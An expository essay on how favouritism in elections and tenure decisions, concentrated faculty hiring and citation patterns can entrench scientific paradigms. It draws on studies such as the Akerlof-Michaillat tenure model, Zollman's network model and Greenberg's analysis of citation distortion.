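The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, whose fellows elect new members department by department. Fisman, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science*, studied elections from 2001 to 2013. They counted a candidate as connected if born in the same city as someone on the department's standing committee, a group of 15 to 23 fellows who organise the election. Hometown ties are a common basis for exchanging favours in China. About one candidate in ten had such a tie, which raised the chance of election by 39 per cent.

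The advantage came entirely from the second stage of the election, a meeting where members of the standing committee can lobby in person. In the first stage, Fellows vote by post after reading written assessments, and connected candidates did no better than others. Among candidates who reached the meeting, 49 per cent of the connected ones won election, compared with 32 per cent of the rest. Strong publication records helped candidates in the postal vote but made little or no difference at the meeting.

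Fisman and colleagues tested whether hometown ties helped candidates because committee members knew more about people from their home towns. Members should have known even more about candidates from their own university or employer, yet those ties gave no consistent advantage. Ties to the standing committees of other departments, which had no say in the election, made no difference. About 40 per cent of elected fellows without a hometown tie had written a paper with more than 100 citations, and those with a tie were half as likely to have done so. Nominees with and without a tie had been about equally good, so the gap arose in the selection.

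The advantage had disappeared by 2009. In 2007 the academies raised the share of votes needed for election from a half to two-thirds, and two national newspapers began printing the lists of candidates. Fisman and colleagues suspect that the higher threshold made it harder for a few influential fellows to get a favourite elected, but they can't separate its effect from that of the publicity. Either way, a modest change in procedure seems to have removed the advantage without anyone dying or retiring.

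Fisman and colleagues estimate that ending hometown favouritism would have raised the share of new fellows with a highly cited paper by only 2.7 percentage points, because few fellows had hometown ties. Other kinds of favouritism, which they could not observe, may have mattered more. Scientists from the same home town may also hold different theories, so hometown favouritism need not have protected any particular paradigm. But it did affect who had power, because election more than doubled a scientist's chance of becoming a dean or university president. Each additional fellow at a university was also associated with about 9.5 million dollars a year in extra government funding.

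## How hiring and training pass an approach to the next generation

Fellows of the Chinese academies elect the people who will vote in later elections. Similarly, university professors with tenure (a permanent post) judge the next candidates and train their successors. In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (2018), the economists George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat modeled this cycle mathematically to find out when it can keep a false paradigm in place.

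The way hiring and training pass on an approach has been compared to an experiment with beetles. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers at the University of Chicago put two species of flour beetle into jars of flour, expecting the fitter species to win every time. One species always died out, but sometimes it was the fitter one. Flour beetles eat eggs, and they eat the other species' eggs more readily than their own. Whichever species became more common therefore destroyed more of its rival's eggs and became more common still.

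### Biased tenure decisions

The model has two paradigms, one of which describes the world better, though nobody knows which. B tenured scientists hold the better paradigm and W hold the worse one, so the better paradigm's share of the field is

σ = B / (B + W).

In one model, each tenured scientist trains students at rate λ and retires at rate δ. Students adopt their adviser's paradigm and keep it for life. When a student comes up for tenure, a tenured scientist chosen at random decides the case, and a candidate who fails leaves the profession.

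Research based on the better paradigm is better on average, but luck and skill also matter, so even an unbiased evaluator makes mistakes. An unbiased evaluator rejects a candidate who holds the better paradigm with probability α and accepts one who holds the worse paradigm with probability β. The power of the field is 1 − β, the probability of rejecting a candidate who holds the worse paradigm. Akerlof and Michaillat borrowed the term from statistics, where power is the probability that a test rejects a false hypothesis.

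They then add homophily, the tendency to favour people who share one's views, as a bias ε between 0 and 1. They multiply an evaluator's usual chances of rejecting a candidate from the better camp and of accepting one from the worse camp by 1 − ε if the evaluator belongs to the better camp, and by 1 + ε if not. The table gives the chances of tenure for α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, invented numbers that make the bias large.

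| Candidate's paradigm | Unbiased evaluator | Evaluator from the better camp | Evaluator from the worse camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Worse | 50% | 25% | 75% |

A candidate meets an evaluator from the better camp with probability σ. Averaging over the two kinds of evaluator, the chance that a better-paradigm candidate fails is α̂ = α(1 + ε − 2εσ), and the chance that a worse-paradigm candidate succeeds is β̂ = β(1 + ε − 2εσ). The better camp grows at rate λ(1 − α̂) − δ and the worse camp at rate λβ̂ − δ. Subtracting one from the other cancels the retirement rate, and the better paradigm's share changes at the rate

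dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)J(σ), where J(σ) = 1 − α̂ − β̂ = 1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ.

J is the better candidates' chance of tenure minus the worse candidates' chance. If J is positive, the better paradigm gains ground. J rises with σ, so it is smallest when almost nobody holds the better paradigm. If J is at least zero even there, the better paradigm wins from any starting point. That condition is

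1 − β ≥ α + ε/(1 + ε),

and Akerlof and Michaillat call a field that meets it high-power. In a low-power field, J is negative when the better paradigm's share is below a threshold,

σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))],

and positive above it. The better paradigm wins if its share starts above σ* and dies out if it starts below. With the numbers in the table, a field needs a power of 73 per cent to be safe from any starting point. Its actual power is 50 per cent, and the threshold is 39 per cent.

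Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a lack of experiments slows the weeding out of false theories but doesn't prevent it. In this model, he is right only if evaluators are unbiased or power, their ability to tell the paradigms apart, is high. If they cannot tell the paradigms apart at all, even a slight bias means that whichever paradigm has the majority wins.

### Six generations of tenure decisions

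The equation describes continuous change but is easier to follow in generations. If every tenured scientist trains the same number of students and then retires, each generation consists entirely of students who won tenure. Suppose 30 scientists in 100 hold the better paradigm. Their students have a 52 per cent chance of tenure, and everybody else's have a 60 per cent chance. If each scientist trains one student, an average of 15.6 students from the first group and 42 from the second win tenure, so the better paradigm's share falls to 27 per cent. The table continues the calculation, with α fixed at 0.4, and gives the percentage of the field that holds the better paradigm.

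| Generation | Power 50%, no bias | Power 50%, bias 0.5 | Power 50%, bias 0.5, larger start | Power 80%, bias 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| 1 | 34 | 27 | 47 | 48 |
| 2 | 38 | 24 | 51 | 73 |
| 3 | 43 | 19 | 56 | 92 |
| 4 | 47 | 15 | 63 | 99 |
| 5 | 52 | 11 | 72 | 100 |
| 6 | 56 | 7 | 81 | 100 |

In the second column, the better paradigm falls from 30 per cent to 7 while the field's professors are replaced six times over. Planck expected the opposite, that new truths would win as their opponents died. The better paradigm loses ground because the professors who remain choose each retiring colleague's replacement, and they prefer candidates who think as they do. The retirement rate also cancels out of the full equation, so earlier retirement would not help the better paradigm win in a low-power field as long as both camps retire at the same rate.

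Departures help the better paradigm only if they come mostly from the other camp. In a field of 100 where 35 people hold the better paradigm, 11 deaths among the other 65 would raise its share to just over 39 per cent, enough to cross the threshold. One death would rarely raise it that far. But the model gives every tenured scientist an equal chance of judging a candidate. In a real field, one professor's opinion may settle half the appointments, and that professor's death would change the field much more than a typical death would.

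The better paradigm can also recover if power increases, perhaps through a better instrument or a new kind of experiment. If power rose to 80 per cent in the sixth generation, when only 7 per cent hold the better paradigm, that paradigm's share would grow to 10, 15, 23, 37 and 59 per cent over the next five generations. A later increase must reach a higher level, because the better paradigm's share falls in the meantime. Power would need to exceed 57 per cent for the paradigm to grow from a share of 30 per cent, and 70 per cent for it to grow from a share of 7 per cent.

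### Converts, outsiders and unequal training

The model's most doubtful assumption is that nobody switches paradigms. Akerlof and Michaillat took it from Kuhn's reading of Planck, but Hull and his co-authors found that about three-quarters of their British scientists accepted evolution within ten years of Darwin's book. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017), an earlier and longer version of the model, lets some students leave their adviser's paradigm. If few leave, the result is much the same, except that a small minority survives. If many leave, and evaluators have at least some ability to tell good work from bad, the better paradigm ends up with a majority from any starting point. Whether a field stays trapped in a worse paradigm therefore depends on how many students switch as well as on bias.

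The model also has no outsiders. In the life sciences, Azoulay and colleagues found that people who moved into a subfield after a star's death had mostly worked on something else before. Akerlof and Michaillat suggest that homophily could explain this pattern. It may, but these newcomers already had posts, so they had not needed the subfield's approval to get one. A modest flow of them would change the result. In the second column of the table, if outsiders who held the better paradigm took one post in ten in each generation, that paradigm's share would rise from 30 to 34 and then 39 per cent, just above the threshold.

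Akerlof and Michaillat also point to a result in Azoulay and colleagues' working paper that fits their model better. After a star scientist died, fewer newcomers entered the subfield if the star had trained many students. Such a star leaves behind more people who share the star's approach and can judge newcomers.

Another assumption is that both camps train students at the same rate. *Beetles* relaxes it and shows that a worse paradigm can win without any bias if its supporters train enough students. With the invented numbers above, where better candidates have a 60 per cent chance of tenure and the others 50 per cent, they need to train just over 20 per cent more. A paradigm that offers many manageable thesis topics could therefore outlast a truer one that offers few. Akerlof and Michaillat report in the later article that their main result also holds if a committee decides tenure, if the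 better camp is more biased than the worse, or if the better camp trains more students.

Nobody has measured the power of a real field. *Beetles* cites an estimate that studies in the social and behavioural sciences had an average statistical power of 24 per cent, at a significance level of 5 per cent. But this is the power of individual studies to detect an effect. Read as tenure rates, the figures would mean that departments turned down only 5 per cent of candidates with the better paradigm and 24 per cent of the rest, and many departments turn down far more. The estimate supports the point that evidence in these fields is weak, but it can't show whether any of them is below the threshold.

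### Heliocentrism, bloodletting and mastectomy

Akerlof and Michaillat support the model with four historical cases. The first is the theory that the earth goes round the sun, which Copernicus published in 1543 but which won few converts for almost a century. In 1551 Erasmus Reinhold used Copernicus's methods to compile important astronomical tables, but he did not believe that the earth moved. In 1609 Kepler published his discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse. Over the next few years Galileo's telescopes showed moons circling Jupiter and phases of Venus that were hard to fit into the old system, and belief in the new one then spread rapidly.

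The Copernican revolution shows that better evidence can start a scientific revolution, but it does not show that bias delayed one. Before the telescope, astronomers could explain awkward observations by adding small circles to the planets' orbits, and they had no strong reason to prefer a moving earth, so their doubts were reasonable. Even the phases of Venus did not settle the matter, because Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth, predicts the same phases. A model in which scientists are unbiased but their evidence has little power to distinguish between theories would also produce a long delay.

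In medicine, Akerlof and Michaillat argue, good evidence existed but did not influence who became a doctor. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients who were bled in the first four days with similar patients who were bled later, and found that the death rate was 76 per cent higher among those bled early. John Hughes Bennett later treated 105 pneumonia patients in Edinburgh without bleeding, and none died, whereas more than a third had died when bleeding was standard. Yet William Osler's leading textbook still recommended local bleeding for some patients in 1909, and the passage remained in editions as late as 1942. The historian John Harley Warner found that doctors thought it wrong to treat an individual according to statistics about strangers.

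In a summary for general readers in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, Michaillat calls Louis's work an early randomised trial, but Louis matched patients and did not assign treatment by chance. He also compared early bleeding with late bleeding rather than with none, and Bennett compared his patients with those from an earlier period. The evidence was good for its time but less decisive than Akerlof and Michaillat suggest. *Beetles* also says, in a sentence the later article omits, that bloodletting declined greatly during the nineteenth century because physicians accepted new theories about the causes of disease, and not because of statistical tests. If so, doctors gave up most of a bad practice without the increase in power that the model requires.

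Trainees in breast surgery qualified by showing that they could perform radical mastectomy, so the profession admitted people according to their skill in a method that was in doubt. The surgeon William Halsted had introduced this highly debilitating operation in the United States in 1892. In 1961 George Crile published matched statistics from the Cleveland Clinic showing that patients lived no longer after it than after much smaller operations, but in 1968 it still accounted for 86 per cent of surgical treatments for breast cancer. A large randomised trial began only after more than ten years of opposition, and its results, published in 1981, confirmed Crile's. Testing Planck's principle would require knowing how many surgeons abandoned the operation after the trial and how many retired, which Akerlof and Michaillat do not report.

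The fourth case comes from economics. In 1887 Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer, argued in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* that an economy could produce more than people were able and willing to buy. A Harvard professor called the idea absurd, and economists ignored it until the Great Depression and Keynes's *General Theory* (1936). But Crocker had no students to put forward for tenure, so his case is better evidence of how a field treats outsiders than of biased promotion.

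All four cases have a selection problem. Historians recognise that a rejected paradigm was better because it eventually won, so the cases leave out fields that are still stuck and the many ideas that deserved rejection. None of the cases includes records of who won a post and what they believed, although that is the mechanism in the model.

### Where professors are trained

Appointment records for American universities show that a small number of universities train most professors. In *Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks*, Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore (2015) treated each appointment in computer science, business and history as a link from the university that awarded the professor's doctorate to the one that hired them. Clauset (2015) reports in an article he co-wrote for Slate that a quarter of universities supplied between 71 and 86 per cent of the tenure-track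 professors in these fields.

Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, studied 295,089 professors at 368 universities between 2011 and 2020. Among those with American doctorates, 80 per cent had trained at 20.4 per cent of the universities. Five universities (Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin-Madison and Stanford) had trained about one in eight, more than all foreign universities combined. Size does not fully explain this concentration, because universities differed more in how many professors they trained than in how many they employed.

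Wapman and colleagues call a department prestigious if other prestigious departments hire its graduates. They find that only 5 to 23 per cent of professors, depending on the field, work at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them. The typical professor moves down, and so can expect to train 2.4 times fewer future professors than their adviser did. Professors from universities that train few academics are also nearly twice as likely to leave in any given year, so attrition concentrates the profession among graduates of a few universities more than hiring alone would.

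These figures could reflect merit, homophily or both. Miuccio, Liu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* that fair selection could produce a large imbalance, because small differences in average ability become large differences in the share of people who meet a very high standard. If 1 per cent of graduates from ordinary universities are good enough for a post, and the average graduate of an elite university is 0.8 standard deviations better, then about 6 per cent of the elite graduates are good enough. Wapman and colleagues told the American Physical Society that they could not say how much of the inequality came from bias towards prestige and how much from merit.

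Some research does suggest that departments copy themselves. A blog post from BMC, a scientific publisher, describes simulations of how universities might choose whom to hire. Two of the rules that the researchers tried reproduced features of real hiring networks. Under one, departments favour universities that have already placed many professors. Under the other, which the researchers call local homophily, they favour the universities where their existing staff studied. That preference is for a shared university, whereas in Akerlof and Michaillat's model people favour colleagues who share their views.

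Entrenchment depends largely on how much the leading departments agree. If Berkeley and Harvard teach rival approaches, concentrated hiring does little to narrow a field. If they teach the same approach, most new professors will know it best wherever they work. Neither group of researchers recorded what the professors thought, so their data cannot distinguish these cases.

### Research topics that arrive with new staff

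In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018), Morgan, Economou and colleagues tested whether new staff bring research topics with them. They used the titles of 200,476 papers by 2,583 computer scientists to find when each department first published on each of five topics. They attributed a department's adoption of a topic to hiring if the first person there to publish on it was a newcomer who had worked on it before.

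Some of these adoptions would appear to come through hiring by chance, because departments are always hiring. To estimate how many, Morgan and colleagues shuffled the paper titles at random among all the authors and years and counted the adoptions that still appeared to come through hiring.

| Topic | Adopted through hiring | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computing | 39% | 20% |
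| Topic modelling | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |

Hiring mattered for four of the five topics, but not for deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks. Morgan and colleagues suggest that deep learning was so popular that existing staff took it up without waiting for a newcomer. Across all five topics, hiring accounted for 88 of 241 adoptions, and in 81 per cent of those the new hire had come from a more prestigious university.

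In the other 153 cases, an existing member of staff took up the topic first. This is some evidence that established scientists can change, though taking up a new topic is much easier than giving up a paradigm. A computer scientist can start work on quantum computing without rejecting any earlier belief. Morgan and colleagues also identified topics only by words in titles, so they probably missed some of the people who brought a topic with them.

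They then simulated how an idea would spread through the hiring network of all 205 departments that grant doctorates in computer science in the United States and Canada. Each department that adopts the idea has one chance to pass it along each hiring link, with probability p, which stands for the quality of the idea. Good ideas spread widely wherever they began. Weaker ideas spread much further if they began at a prestigious department. Morgan and colleagues summarise the exchange between quality and prestige as

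p* = −p / log(1 − d),

where d is 0.1 for the top tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth and so on, and ideas with the same p* reach about the same share of the network. An idea from the middle of the ranking (d = 0.5) therefore needs a p about 6.6 times as high as one from the top tenth. A top department's idea that passes along 5 per cent of links would do as well as a middling department's idea that passes along 33 per cent.

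These simulations assume that an idea's quality is unrelated to where it starts and that ideas travel mainly along hiring links. Morgan and colleagues added random jumps to represent conferences and journals, which helped the lowest-ranked departments only modestly. The spread of deep learning suggests that ideas can travel outside hiring much faster than these jumps imply. Ideas have also spread through hiring. Physicists took up Feynman diagrams, a way of drawing and calculating particle interactions, partly because universities hired a small group of postdoctoral researchers from a single institution.

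### Students who leave their adviser's subject

Whether hiring preserves an approach depends on how closely students stick to what they learned. If those who leave their adviser's subject do worse, fields will tend to reproduce themselves even without bias. The evidence on whether they do worse is mixed, because the answer depends on how one defines success.

*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* found that trainees in biomedical research were more likely to get an independent research post if their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors had published on dissimilar subjects, which suggests that laboratories reward people who can connect two areas. Among those who got a post, however, those whose work resembled their doctoral mentor's trained the most researchers. A person who combines two approaches may find a job more easily but pass the combination on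 to fewer people. In Akerlof and Michaillat's terms, students who stay close to their mentor's work would have a higher λ, which gives an established approach an advantage whether or not it is true.

Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, counted the doctoral students later supervised by more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Scientists who had had several supervisors tended to train more students. Those whose supervisors came from very different specialities were more likely to train many students, but also more likely to train none. Wuestman and colleagues call this a high-risk strategy, in which combining unrelated expertise often fails but sometimes produces something new.

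Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields*, studied scientific distinction among nearly 40,000 scientists. They found that the most successful protégés worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. Independence may have made them successful, or able people may be more likely to work independently. In either case, leaving the adviser's topic does not appear to put students at a general disadvantage.

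People who learned a subject from its leading figures are over-represented among its next leaders. Reyes Gonzalez, González Brambila and Veloso (2018), in *Birth of prominent scientists*, examined physicists working in Mexico between 1984 and 2001. Those who published their first papers with a highly productive scientist went on to publish 28 per cent more than other newcomers, and were about 2.5 times as likely to become stars. Star scientists probably choose the most promising students, so training explains only part of the difference.

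### When stubbornness helps

Kuhn argued in *The Essential Tension*, a 1959 lecture, that scientists should not give up their teachers' ideas readily. He thought they need both a firm commitment to the tradition they were trained in and a willingness to break with it, and that the two pull against each other. Students learn from textbooks that present settled solutions, and this narrow training lets them work on detailed problems without arguing about foundations. It also gives them firm expectations, like those that helped Röntgen recognise an anomaly. Kuhn added that, strictly speaking, the group rather than each individual must have both qualities. A field can therefore manage with some stubborn members and some restless ones.

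In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman explained how stubbornness can help science, using stomach ulcers as his example. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in samples of stomach tissue, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. The researchers who dropped it had responded sensibly to the evidence, but nearly all of them did so at once, which left hardly anybody to discover that the evidence was misleading.

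In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two methods whose success rates they don't know. Each uses the method that he or she currently thinks better, sees the results, shares them with some colleagues and updates his or her beliefs by the rules of probability. A scientist's belief about a method can be written as two numbers, a and b, which work like imaginary past successes and failures. The expected success rate is a/(a + b). After s successes in n new trials, it becomes

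(a + s) / (a + b + n).

In a simplified example, everyone knows that the old treatment works half the time, and a new one really works 60 per cent of the time. Ten doctors all start as if they had already seen the new treatment work for 6 of 10 patients, so they expect it to work 60 per cent of the time. One of them gives it to ten patients and only three recover. A result at least that bad happens by chance about one time in eighteen. If all ten doctors see this result before anyone has more data, their estimate falls to 9/20, or 45 per cent. They return to the old treatment, and nobody ever learns that the new one was better. A more stubborn doctor, who started as if it had worked for 60 of 100 patients, would now expect 57 per cent and keep using it, producing evidence that could bring the others back. If the new treatment actually worked only 40 per cent of the time, the stubborn doctor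 would also give it up, after about a hundred patients.

In Zollman's model, an unpopular method can survive long enough to get a fair test if scientists hold strong initial beliefs or see only a few of their colleagues' results. Limiting the results they see stops one unlucky experiment from persuading everybody. Groups with limited communication reached the truth more often than groups in which everyone saw everything, but took longer. When Zollman combined both features, scientists disagreed indefinitely and the group failed to settle on the truth, so diversity helps only if it is temporary. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) later showed that limited communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, for example because the methods differ little or the experiments are small.

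Zollman's scientists decide only what they work on, so a stubborn one who keeps testing an unfashionable idea adds evidence. Akerlof and Michaillat's scientists decide who gets a job, so a stubborn one who rejects other people's students removes a source of evidence. But stubborn evaluators can also protect a minority that is right. *Beetles* shows that stronger favouritism among supporters of the better paradigm lowers the share of the field they need to win. With the numbers used above, they need 39 per cent when both camps are equally biased. They would need 26 per cent if they hired only their own kind, and 78 per cent if they judged every candidate impartially while their opponents remained biased.

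## How citations keep attention on established work

Scientists can keep an approach prominent by citing it, even if they don't sit on a committee. Researchers find much of what they read through the reference lists of other papers, so a widely cited paper reaches more readers, some of whom cite it in turn. Sociologists call this process, in which an early lead grows, cumulative advantage.

A simple model shows how far luck alone can take a paper. Suppose A and B are equally good and have one citation each. Every later author cites one of them, and the chance of choosing A equals A's share of the citations so far:

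P(A) = a / (a + b).

Suppose two papers, A and B, are equally good and start with no citations. Each new author cites one of them, with probability proportional to one plus its citations so far. The first author is equally likely to cite either. If the first cites A, the second cites A with probability 2/3, and if the second also cites A, the third does so with probability 3/4. A's share of the citations eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1. So half the time, one of the two papers ends up with more than three-quarters of the citations.

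In 1968 the American sociologist Robert Merton made a similar argument about people, which he called the Matthew effect after the Gospel passage in which those who have receive more. He thought well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for the same work. Their reputation also attracts money and able students, who improve their later work. Merton pointed out that the French Academy has only 40 seats, so someone who just misses election may be as good as those elected but has much less prestige. Comparing winners with near-winners should therefore show what prestige adds.

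### A prize and the papers written before it

In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) made this comparison with 424 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. An appointment brings a large research budget as well as prestige, and the money could improve a scientist's later papers. Azoulay and colleagues therefore concentrated on papers published before the appointment. If people began citing those papers more or less often, the cause could not be a change in the papers themselves.

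Azoulay and colleagues matched 3,636 of the investigators' 7,469 papers with control papers from the same year and journal that had a similar number of authors and almost the same citation record up to the appointment. The control papers came from 2,375 scientists who had won prizes early in their careers.

Matching only the scientists, and not the journals they published in, would have exaggerated the effect of prestige. In that comparison, papers that investigators wrote after their appointment had about 10 more citations each than those of the matched scientists, a lead of 12 per cent. Matching the papers by journal as well removed more than a third of that lead. Papers written before the appointment had only a slight rise in citations in the first year after it, which then faded.

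Most of that rise came from papers published in the year just before the appointment. Over the next ten years, they received 24 more citations than their controls, which averaged 68. That would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Among these recent papers, the gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals, and it was also larger for papers on novel topics and papers by less eminent scientists. Readers seem to rely on an author's reputation mainly when they have little other evidence of a paper's quality.

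Even this modest estimate may be too high. The newest papers could be matched on at most a year of citations, and the selection committee may have appointed their authors because it already saw that the papers were important. Azoulay and colleagues found that the extra citations did not come disproportionately from elite scientists, the group the committee was drawn from. That rules out committee members simply citing their own choices, but they may still have recognised good papers early. MIT News reports a 12 per cent rise for the published version of the study and quotes Azoulay as saying that the effect was not "overwhelming".

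Extra prestige seems to do little to keep an eminent scientist's older papers in use. But everyone in the study had already won some recognition, so it cannot show how an unknown author's paper would fare. By design, it also excludes the money and students that Merton thought reputation attracts.

### Promotion after a death

In *Death of the salesman but not the sales force*, Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan (2019) compared citations to papers by eminent scientists who had died with citations to equivalent papers by scientists who were still alive. Citations to the dead scientists' papers rose, although the papers themselves had not changed. The researchers attribute most of the rise to a burst of efforts by the dead scientists' associates to win recognition for them.

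Informational inefficiency means that attention does not follow merit as closely as it could. One reason is that nobody can read everything, so reminders affect what people cite. Scientists are also expected to be disinterested, which makes it awkward to promote their own work, though presumably less awkward to praise a dead colleague's.

Citations to a star's papers can rise after the star's death even though newcomers to the subfield mostly build on other literature, because the star's associates and admirers can go on citing the old papers. A rising citation count is therefore poor evidence that the star's approach is gaining ground.

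### Crowded fields

Attention may also stay on established work because there is too much new work to read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014 across 241 subjects, comparing years in which a subject produced few papers with years in which it produced many. The table shows the share of citations in electrical and electronic engineering that went to the most-cited and least-cited papers as the field grew.

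| Papers published a year | Top 0.1% of papers | Top 1% of papers | Bottom 50% of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans listed each subject's 50 most-cited papers every year and calculated the rank correlation between consecutive lists, which is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top papers kept their citations from year to year, while papers just outside the top 1 per cent lost about 17 per cent of theirs each year.

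New papers rarely joined the leading group, and those that did rose faster in larger fields. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, a successful paper typically took nine years to reach the top 0.1 per cent, which is consistent with readers finding it gradually through other papers' references. In a field with 100,000 papers a year, it took less than a year. Cumulative advantage therefore seems to protect papers already at the top of a large field, but no longer to help good new papers rise gradually.

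Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Overloaded readers and referees understand a new paper by relating it to ones they know, so authors present their work as an extension of famous papers and avoid ideas that are hard to connect to them. New ideas may also interfere with one another when they arrive too quickly. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. When grains fall slowly, a single grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small avalanches disrupt one another and none spreads far.

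Some of the increase in stability may only reflect larger citation counts. A paper that averages 10 citations a year will often get 7 or 13 by chance, which is enough to change the order of a top-50 list. One that averages 1,000 will usually get between 940 and 1,060. The ranking would therefore be steadier in a large field even if readers behaved the same way.

Fields also tend to grow as they age, and ageing may be why they settle on their main ideas. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans controlled for the passage of time and fixed differences between subjects. A tenfold increase in papers raised the rank correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Two tenfold increases would raise it by 0.18, but the gap between fields with 1,000 and 100,000 papers is 0.49. Size still matters, but most of that gap probably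 has other causes.

The supplement also includes a result that bears on Planck's principle. In electrical engineering, the same author became about 2 percentage points more likely to cite a paper in the top 0.1 per cent when the field grew tenfold. The field's size at the time of writing mattered 16 to 30 times as much as its size when the author first published. So veterans who trained in a small field adapt to a crowded one, and replacing them with younger people would not broaden the field's reading.

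Chu and Evans suggest a clearer hierarchy of journals, in which the most prestigious reserve space for work that departs from established papers. This would concentrate attention, but it would also give editors more power, and evidence from economics suggests that editors and referees favour people they know.

### How a weak claim became accepted

Chu and Evans counted citations without asking whether the papers were right. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, read the papers behind a single claim: that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce the protein β amyloid and are injured by it. β amyloid is better known for building up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, but the claim about muscle could be wrong whatever the protein does in the brain.

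Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, found 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements. Only ten of the papers tested whether β amyloid or its precursors were abnormally present in the patients' muscle. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these experiments, or about 50 each, compared with about two each for the other six.

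Greenberg thought the serious weaknesses were in the four heavily cited papers, not the six neglected ones. The four gave no count of affected muscle fibres, and their reagents could not reliably distinguish β amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. Three of the neglected papers, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. The researchers found no affected fibres in 28 of these patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres.

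Two more of the neglected papers came from the laboratory that produced the four supportive ones, so authors were passing over inconvenient results rather than a rival group. One of these two papers received no citations from the laboratory itself, which cited other experimental papers on β amyloid 104 times.

Review articles did most to spread the claim. If 20 papers cite a review that cites four experiments, there are 80 chains of citation leading to those experiments, even without any new experiments. Greenberg found that 95 per cent of all chains in the network passed through four reviews by the same research group. By 2007, 220,553 chains supported the claim and 28 were critical of it. These figures overstate the imbalance because chains multiply, but individual citations still favoured the claim by 636 to 21.

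Some authors cited a guess as if it were fact. One of the four supportive papers had suggested that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as showing that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations for the idea that β amyloid comes first, nine were to papers that did not address the question. Greenberg also used freedom of information law to obtain nine successful grant proposals from the NIH, and found selective or inaccurate citation in eight.

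He then simulated what would have happened if every author who supported the claim had also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers joined the supportive ones as authorities, the papers on which the network's citations converge. Selective citation was therefore enough to produce the imbalance, but the simulation doesn't show that anyone intended it. Many authors may not have known of the contrary papers, since no review mentioned them. Researchers who know of contrary work may still forget it. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecture on bias in research, a psychologist recalls leaving a contrary twin study out of talks for a year or two, despite having worked with its authors.

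Greenberg studied a single network and classified the statements largely by himself, with a colleague checking 17 per cent of the papers. His study shows how a field can come to accept a weak claim, but not how often this happens.

### Subfields that only their own circle cites

A claim that spreads mainly among people who work together might do badly once other people test it. In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Donghyun Kang and three co-authors looked for this pattern in 28,504 biomedical subfields drawn from the study of star scientists' deaths.

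They used software to place every paper on two maps with 100 dimensions each. On the social map, papers are close together if their authors belong to the same circle of collaborators, and on the scientific map if they share subject headings. The distance between two papers is

distance = 1 − cos(θ),

where θ is the angle between their positions, so it is 0 if they lie in the same direction. A subfield's diffusion index is the average distance between its papers and the papers that cited them in the current or previous year. A low social index means that most of the citations come from the subfield's own circle.

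They defined a collapse by comparing the citations a subfield received in year t, c(t), with the number two years earlier:

z = [c(t) − c(t − 2) − m] / s.

Here m and s are the average and standard deviation of these two-year changes over the subfield's life. Suppose citations usually rise by 2 over two years, with a standard deviation of 10. A fall of 38 then gives z = −4, which is extreme, since the lowest value in the data is −5.2. A subfield counts as collapsed if its z was in the bottom 0.5 per cent of all values and its later changes were also negative on average. By this definition, 4,480 subfields collapsed, or about one in six.

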